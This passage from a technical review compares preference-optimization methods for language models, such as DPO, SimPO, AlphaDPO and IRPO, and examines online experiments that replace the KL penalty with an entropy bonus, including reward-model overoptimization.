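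The SimPO and AlphaDPO grids were the same size but covered different values. The largest β listed for SimPO is 8, while two of the four final AlphaDPO runs used 10. None of AlphaDPO's final margins (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6) appears in its stated list of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the actual search was wider than the published one. In AlphaDPO's favor, Wu and colleagues also varied α alone, starting from SimPO at α = 0, and report improvements on all four models.

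In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaDPO and SimPO themselves and got a different result. AlphaDPO won in only one of their four settings, by 52.4 to 50.7, and lost the others by 0.4, 3.3 and 4.7 points. Three of the four settings use the same model families and data sources as Wu and colleagues', so AlphaDPO's advantage over SimPO doesn't seem robust.

An ablation in the AlphaDPO paper bears more directly on the reference. Wu and colleagues replaced the adaptive part of the margin with the supervised model's log-ratio alone, once with the sign it has in DPO and once with the opposite sign. On Llama 3 with the stronger reward model, both versions scored 56.3, against 55.6 for SimPO. On Mistral, the version with DPO's sign scored 28.6 and the version with the opposite sign scored 32.2, against 30.2 for SimPO. If the supervised model helped for the reason DPO's derivation gives,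 reversing its sign should have lowered the scores. But the largest α in their grid was 0.2, so the supervised model had little influence in either version.

### Separating the reference from length normalization

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, so if it beats DPO, that doesn't show that removing the reference helped. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the reference's effect by also training SimPO without length normalization, which is the plain loss with a margin. This version beat DPO by 2.2 points on Llama 3, 10.2 on Mistral and 1.0 on Gemma 2, but lost by 1.9 on Llama 3 with the stronger reward model.

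This looks better for the plain loss than Liu and colleagues' result. The margin may explain some of the difference, and the data probably matter too. Pan and colleagues measured the difference in length between the two responses in each pair as a share of the longer one. It averaged 47% in the original UltraFeedback pairs, which Liu and colleagues used, but 22% to 30% in pairs that Pan and colleagues sampled from the model they were about to train. Wu and colleagues used a similar procedure to get their data. When the two responses are closer in length, the plain loss is less likely to teach the model to write longer answers.

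Pan and colleagues' comparison of DPO and SimPO fits this explanation. They trained base models on the original pairs and instruction-tuned models on the newly sampled ones. The last two columns of the table show DPO with an already trained model as its reference.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | DPO, DPO-trained reference | DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
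| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | 34.7 | 27.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

SimPO clearly won on the base models, where the two responses differed most in length, and DPO won narrowly on the instruction-tuned models. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's advantage comes from length normalization and shrinks when the responses have similar lengths. But the base and instruction-tuned models also differ in their earlier training, so the length gap may not fully explain the results.

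The hyperparameter search was more even here than in the AlphaDPO paper. It covered seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then learning rates for the two best settings of each method. DPO's best β on both base models was 0.005, the lowest value tested, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

### Using a trained model as the reference

The last two columns of that table give results for DPO with a different reference model, but without length normalization or a margin. Pan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then returned to the supervised model and trained it with DPO, using the first model as the reference. Using the DPO-trained reference improved on ordinary DPO in all four settings. Using the SimPO-trained reference improved on ordinary DPO in three settings and on SimPO in all four.

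Longer training doesn't explain the gains. On the two Llama models, two epochs of ordinary DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2, below the 12.5 and 39.3 from the two-step procedure.

Nor does DPO's optimum. If the first run reaches its optimum with strength β₁, its policy is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β₁), where π_SFT is the supervised model. A second run with strength β₂ and that policy as the reference then has the optimum

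π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)(1/β₁ + 1/β₂))

which is the optimum of a single DPO run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For Llama 3.2 3B Base, β₁ was 0.005 and β₂ was 0.05, which is equivalent to one run with β = 0.0045. Such a small change in β should hardly matter, yet the score rose by 2 points. Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of the data. In their account, a trained reference gives more weight to pairs that the model can learn well and less to pairs that are too hard or conflict with what it is learning, whereas ordinary DPO starts with equal weights.

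A SimPO-trained reference also brings the effects of length normalization and the margin into DPO, whose loss has neither. DPO can therefore benefit from what the reference model learned through reference-free training, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to either having a reference or removing it.

Jang and colleagues replace the reference model with a classifier trained to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They use the classifier's odds to estimate π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x), where π_w and π_l are the distributions that produced the preferred and rejected responses. Without length normalization, the loss of their method, IRPO, is exactly the DPO loss with a reference proportional to that ratio, although they present IRPO as not needing a reference model. Because the classifier is trained on the preference labels, this reference usually assigns the preferred response a higher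 probability and acts like a SimPO margin that varies from pair to pair.

Replacing DPO's supervised reference with the classifier raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two versions of the Llama 3 data and by 2.7 points on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, but lowered it by 2.2 points on a Mistral base model. Adding length normalization barely changed the win rate on the instruction-tuned Mistral model and raised it by a further 1.3, 4.0 and 4.9 points in the other three settings. In these runs, length normalization generally had a larger effect than replacing the reference.

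### Tuning, noise and judges

None of the tables above reports a spread over repeated runs, and the same method's score can differ by about 5 points between two papers. DPO on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scored 20.3 for Wu and colleagues and 25.4 for Jang and colleagues, on the same preference data. On Llama 3 with the stronger reward model, the scores were 51.9 and 46.6. Even the untrained models differed by about 1 point between the papers. Wu and colleagues also list DPO twice for this Llama 3 setting, with raw win rates of 50.8 and 53.3. Most of the reported gains of one method over another are smaller than the 5-point differences.

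Çağatan and Akgün report that they ran one seed per configuration. They also tried to add the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data but dropped it because DPO didn't beat the supervised model on it and results varied greatly from run to run.

The range of β values tried can determine the result of a comparison. Wu and colleagues tried CPO only with β between 0.01 and 0.1, although Liu and colleagues had found that CPO's main term, used alone, works best at β = 100. CPO trailed DPO by 10 to 15 points in three of the four settings, but we can't tell how much of that gap comes from β and how much from CPO's supervised term. Tuning β can also reverse a ranking. ORPO's published score of 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 beat the 13.42 of Zephyr, a DPO model with β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues beat both scores using DPO with β = 0.01.

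The correction for length affects the results as much as the training does. In Wu and colleagues' raw win rates, SimPO was level with DPO or slightly behind in every setting except Mistral, so in the other settings it leads only after the correction. IRPO without length normalization shows the opposite pattern on the instruction-tuned Mistral, where it beat DPO by 15.4 points in raw win rate but by only 2.7 after the correction. The correction matters even more for the plain loss, because the model trained with it wrote answers over three times as long as the supervised model's.

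GPT-4 also scored the original UltraFeedback responses, and GPT-4 models judge AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues describe training on such data as distillation from stronger models and note that model judges tend to rate their own outputs higher. They did no human evaluation. A loss that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely could therefore score higher on this benchmark without producing answers that people prefer.

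The models trained in these experiments have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the benchmark is barely sensitive enough to show an effect in the smallest ones. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 4.82 before training and between 4.75 and 5.89 afterward for β between 0.005 and 0.1.

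## Training experiments with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

The experiments so far used fixed pairs of responses, so training never scored new text from the model. If the plain loss is the closed form of a maximum-entropy objective, researchers can optimize that objective directly by having the model write responses, scoring them with a reward model and adding an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün ran this online test in September 2025 and found that training was stable with a KL penalty but not with the entropy bonus.

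### Online training at three model sizes

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the TL;DR summarization task. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model with an added linear layer that outputs a score. The training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), generates several responses to each prompt, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and makes the better responses more likely.

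In the KL runs, the reward for a response was

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

with β = 0.05. In the entropy runs it was

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5. The second formula adds a length-normalized entropy bonus. The study comprised more than 40 runs of about one epoch each, and GPT-4o-mini judged the win rates.

At a learning rate of 1e-6, the KL runs were stable, but the entropy runs on the 1B and 6.9B models overoptimized. Lowering the rate to 1e-7 prevented overoptimization in the 1B model, which then improved on its supervised baseline. However, it improved just as much with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the low learning rate kept training stable and the entropy bonus had no added benefit.

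The 2.8B model did worse with the entropy bonus, failing to beat its supervised baseline at any setting. Çağatan and Akgün trained it with the bonus only at learning rates of 1e-7 and 5e-8, while the KL penalty worked at a rate 10 to 20 times as high. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the poor result, because they tried six coefficients and two learning rates for the entropy bonus at each model size, but only one of each for the standard KL setup.

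### Why a KL penalty pulls the policy back

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the restoring force that the KL penalty provides and the entropy bonus doesn't. Suppose the reward model gives an ordinary 50-token summary a reward of 0 and mistakenly gives a flawed summary of the same length a reward of 3. Under the supervised model, the ordinary summary has a log-probability of −50 and the flawed one −200. The table shows the flawed summary's total reward as training makes that summary more likely, with β = 0.05 in both columns.

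| Policy's log-probability of the flawed summary | Total reward with KL penalty | Total reward with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −200 (start) | 3.0 | 3.20 |
| −140 | 0 | 3.14 |
| −50 | −4.5 | 3.05 |

If the ordinary summary's probability doesn't change, its total reward is 0 with the KL penalty and 0.05 with the entropy bonus. Under the KL penalty, the flawed summary loses its advantage when its log-probability reaches −140, at which point the model is still e^90 times as likely to write the ordinary summary. Under the entropy bonus, the flawed summary keeps nearly all of its advantage. Even at β = 0.5, the largest coefficient tested, its total reward falls from 5.0 to 3.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary summary.

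*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and an anchor term, β E[log π_ref(y|x)], and weights them separately. The anchor term favors text to which the supervised model assigns high probability. Deleting the reference removes only this term, which in the example is −10 for the flawed summary and −2.5 for the ordinary one.

If the entropy term has weight α and the cross-entropy term that anchors the policy to π_ref has weight β, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) exp(r(x, y)/α). Setting β to zero gives the maximum-entropy optimum. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports the best results with α somewhat larger than β, so extra entropy can be useful with the anchor in place.

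### Reversing the sign of the entropy term

Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalizing entropy, partly because other researchers had used low entropy as a reward when training models to reason. On the 1B model at 1e-6, where the bonus had failed, training was stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 gave a win rate competitive with those of the KL runs. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled improvement. On the 2.8B model, no coefficient produced a stable improvement over the supervised baseline at either 1e-7 or 5e-8.

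An entropy penalty can't regularize the optimum. Leaving aside length normalization, expected reward minus β times entropy is highest when the policy always gives the highest-reward response, which also maximizes expected reward alone. The stability at 1B must therefore come from how training proceeded, possibly because the policy starts as the supervised model. The penalty then initially favors text to which the supervised model assigns high probability, much as the anchor term does. But as the policy drifts, the penalty shifts toward favoring text that the current policy makes likely.

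The two model sizes also responded to the coefficient in opposite ways. At 1B, a small coefficient was too loose and a large one too conservative, while at 2.8B, the smallest coefficient stalled learning and coefficients of 0.1 or more led to overoptimization. The entropy term is also small relative to the reward. If two summaries differ by half a nat per token in average log-probability, a coefficient of 0.05 changes the gap between their rewards by only 0.025, whereas normalized rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. It would be surprising if such a small term determined whether training is stable, and with one seed per configuration, the results could be due to chance.

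### Tightening the clipping range

Overly large steps do not seem to explain the overoptimization, because the 2.8B model still overoptimized when Çağatan and Akgün tightened the limit on them. The RLOO implementation used the clipped loss of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which stops reinforcing a response once its probability has moved too far since the model generated it. The usual limit is 20%, and they reduced it to 0.01%, at a learning rate of 5e-8.

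They also measured the KL divergence between successive policies. It kept rising in the entropy runs, even those that ended well, but stayed stable in runs with the KL penalty and the same algorithm. They suggest that optimizing the reward without an anchor produces sharper gradients, and conclude that both the objective and the algorithm contribute to the drift.

The clipping test rules out less than it seems to. Clipping removes the gradient only after a response's probability has crossed the limit, so it never restricts the first update on each new batch. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, also rescales small gradients, so tighter clipping doesn't necessarily make the remaining steps smaller. The comparison with the KL runs is better evidence that the objective matters.

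### Limits of the comparison

The entropy bonus was much weaker than the KL penalty it replaced, so the experiments don't compare regularizers of equal strength. In the KL runs, a change of one nat in a response's total log-probability changed its reward by 0.05. In the entropy runs, for a response of the maximum length, 53 tokens, the same change altered the reward by 0.5/53, or about 0.009, with the largest entropy coefficient and by 0.0002 with the smallest.

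A stronger bonus probably wouldn't have helped. Without length normalization, a bonus with β = 0.05 would have the same weight per nat as the KL penalty, but the problem of junk strings would return. With Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a limit of 53 tokens, a single good summary would need a reward about 29 higher than that of the junk strings to be as likely as all of them combined. Normalized rewards don't realistically differ by that much.

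Çağatan and Akgün also report that entropy correlates with overoptimization, but this doesn't show that entropy causes it. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar text may have higher next-token entropy as a result. The zero-coefficient run at 1e-7 is more informative because the 1B model improved without the bonus. The study covers one summarization task and one family of fairly small models.

These results are consistent with the proof that the plain loss and the entropy objective have the same optimum under its stated conditions, because methods with the same closed-form optimum can still behave very differently in training. Online training computes gradients on text sampled from the current policy, using a learned reward model that can be inaccurate on text unlike its training data, whereas the plain loss computes gradients on fixed pairs.

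### Why fixed data may help

Çağatan and Akgün attribute SimPO's success on fixed data to implicit stabilizers, mainly the target margin and the limits that the dataset imposes. They note that low learning rates don't fully explain this success, because one of SimPO's Llama 3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO.

The dataset explanation seems stronger. Offline training has no separate reward model and never scores new strings, so it can't reward a new string for exploiting a reward model's error. Its gradient on a pair also fades once the policy separates the two responses by a wide margin. RLOO, which trains online, keeps reinforcing a flawed response as long as it scores better than the other samples.

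Fixed data don't prevent overoptimization, however. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a policy's implicit reward can become unreliable in less than an epoch, even with a reference model. They tried a reported fix, adding a chi-squared penalty to DPO, but couldn't reproduce the claimed stability.

Their case for the margin is weaker, since larger margins made overoptimization worse in their own offline runs at the higher learning rate.

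### Entropy bonuses in reasoning tasks

Related work mostly trains language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This gives the models less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, but researchers have still found entropy bonuses hard to control.

Several of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like RLOO, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averaged the bonus over tokens, as Çağatan and Akgün did. In its training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy exploded at step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005 but did not explode with 0.001. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports that with a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly and answer length increased sharply on both of its datasets.

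The right coefficient also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025) used the same coefficient to train a 3-billion-parameter model on two datasets. Entropy fell when the data contained only mathematics and rose excessively when it also contained code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training failures, adds that the right coefficient can change during a run, so one that works at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

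Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found almost no gain from adding an entropy bonus to GRPO and gives a theoretical reason. For a bonus with weight λ, the bound on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best reward includes the term

λ log(number of possible responses / number of optimal responses)

This is the problem of counting junk responses again. In the earlier example with e^100 good 100-token responses, the term is about 937λ. At λ = 0.001 it is 0.94, nearly the whole value of a correct answer worth 1. This is an upper bound on the loss, which may be much smaller. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when fewer than 5 were.

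Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 can turn the policy into a uniform distribution, and they blame the many tokens with negligible probability. The entropy gradient multiplies the change in each token's probability by 1 + log π, which is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens. They add up this factor over the vocabulary and the length of the answer. Their sum exaggerates the pressure on any one token, because an unlikely token's probability also changes more slowly in a softmax model. They acknowledge that the sum is a diagnostic and doesn't measure the actual update.

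They also argue that lowering entropy is better behaved than raising it, since it pushes negligible probabilities toward zero. This would fit the reversed-sign result at 1B but not the one at 2.8B. *Policy Split* (2026) found no such asymmetry. It raised the entropy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's normal mode in one test and lowered it in another, and performance fell both times.

In the *Magistral* experiments, a KL penalty mainly hindered training, because the model was supposed to move far from where it started. Keeping a model close to its starting point is probably most useful when the reward is unreliable on unfamiliar text, as it is with a learned reward model.

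*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* shows that entropy maximization can also fail outside language models, in control problems that need precise, low-entropy behavior.

### Methods that make entropy work or replace the reference

Some modified entropy bonuses help. Shen computes entropy only over the model's most likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training, which improved on the baselines across several mathematics benchmarks. This favors a uniform distribution over tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so it restores some of the knowledge that a uniform reference lacks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that their value depends heavily on context.

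Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) present the nearest contrary result in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. Their method, QEMPO, maximizes entropy while requiring expected reward to be at least as high as that of the RLHF policy. Its optimum is the maximum-entropy policy, and its offline loss is the plain reference-free loss. They report more diverse outputs than with RLHF and no loss of quality. But their online version applies the entropy term only to correct responses, so it doesn't reward the model for spreading probability over incorrect ones. Çağatan and Akgün's bonus had no such filter, and one would be hard to apply to summaries, which have no simple test of correctness.

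Online training can also drop the reference by using a different regularizer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the squared size of the policy's gradient. They argue that a reward model's errors often appear as sharp peaks, where slightly different responses get very different scores, and that the penalty steers training toward flatter regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and neither assumption holds for text. But in RLHF experiments, including TL;DR, they report higher GPT-judged win rates than with a KL penalty. They also found that gradient size correlates with the reward model's accuracy, which fits Çağatan and Akgün's suggestion that training without an anchor produces sharper gradients.
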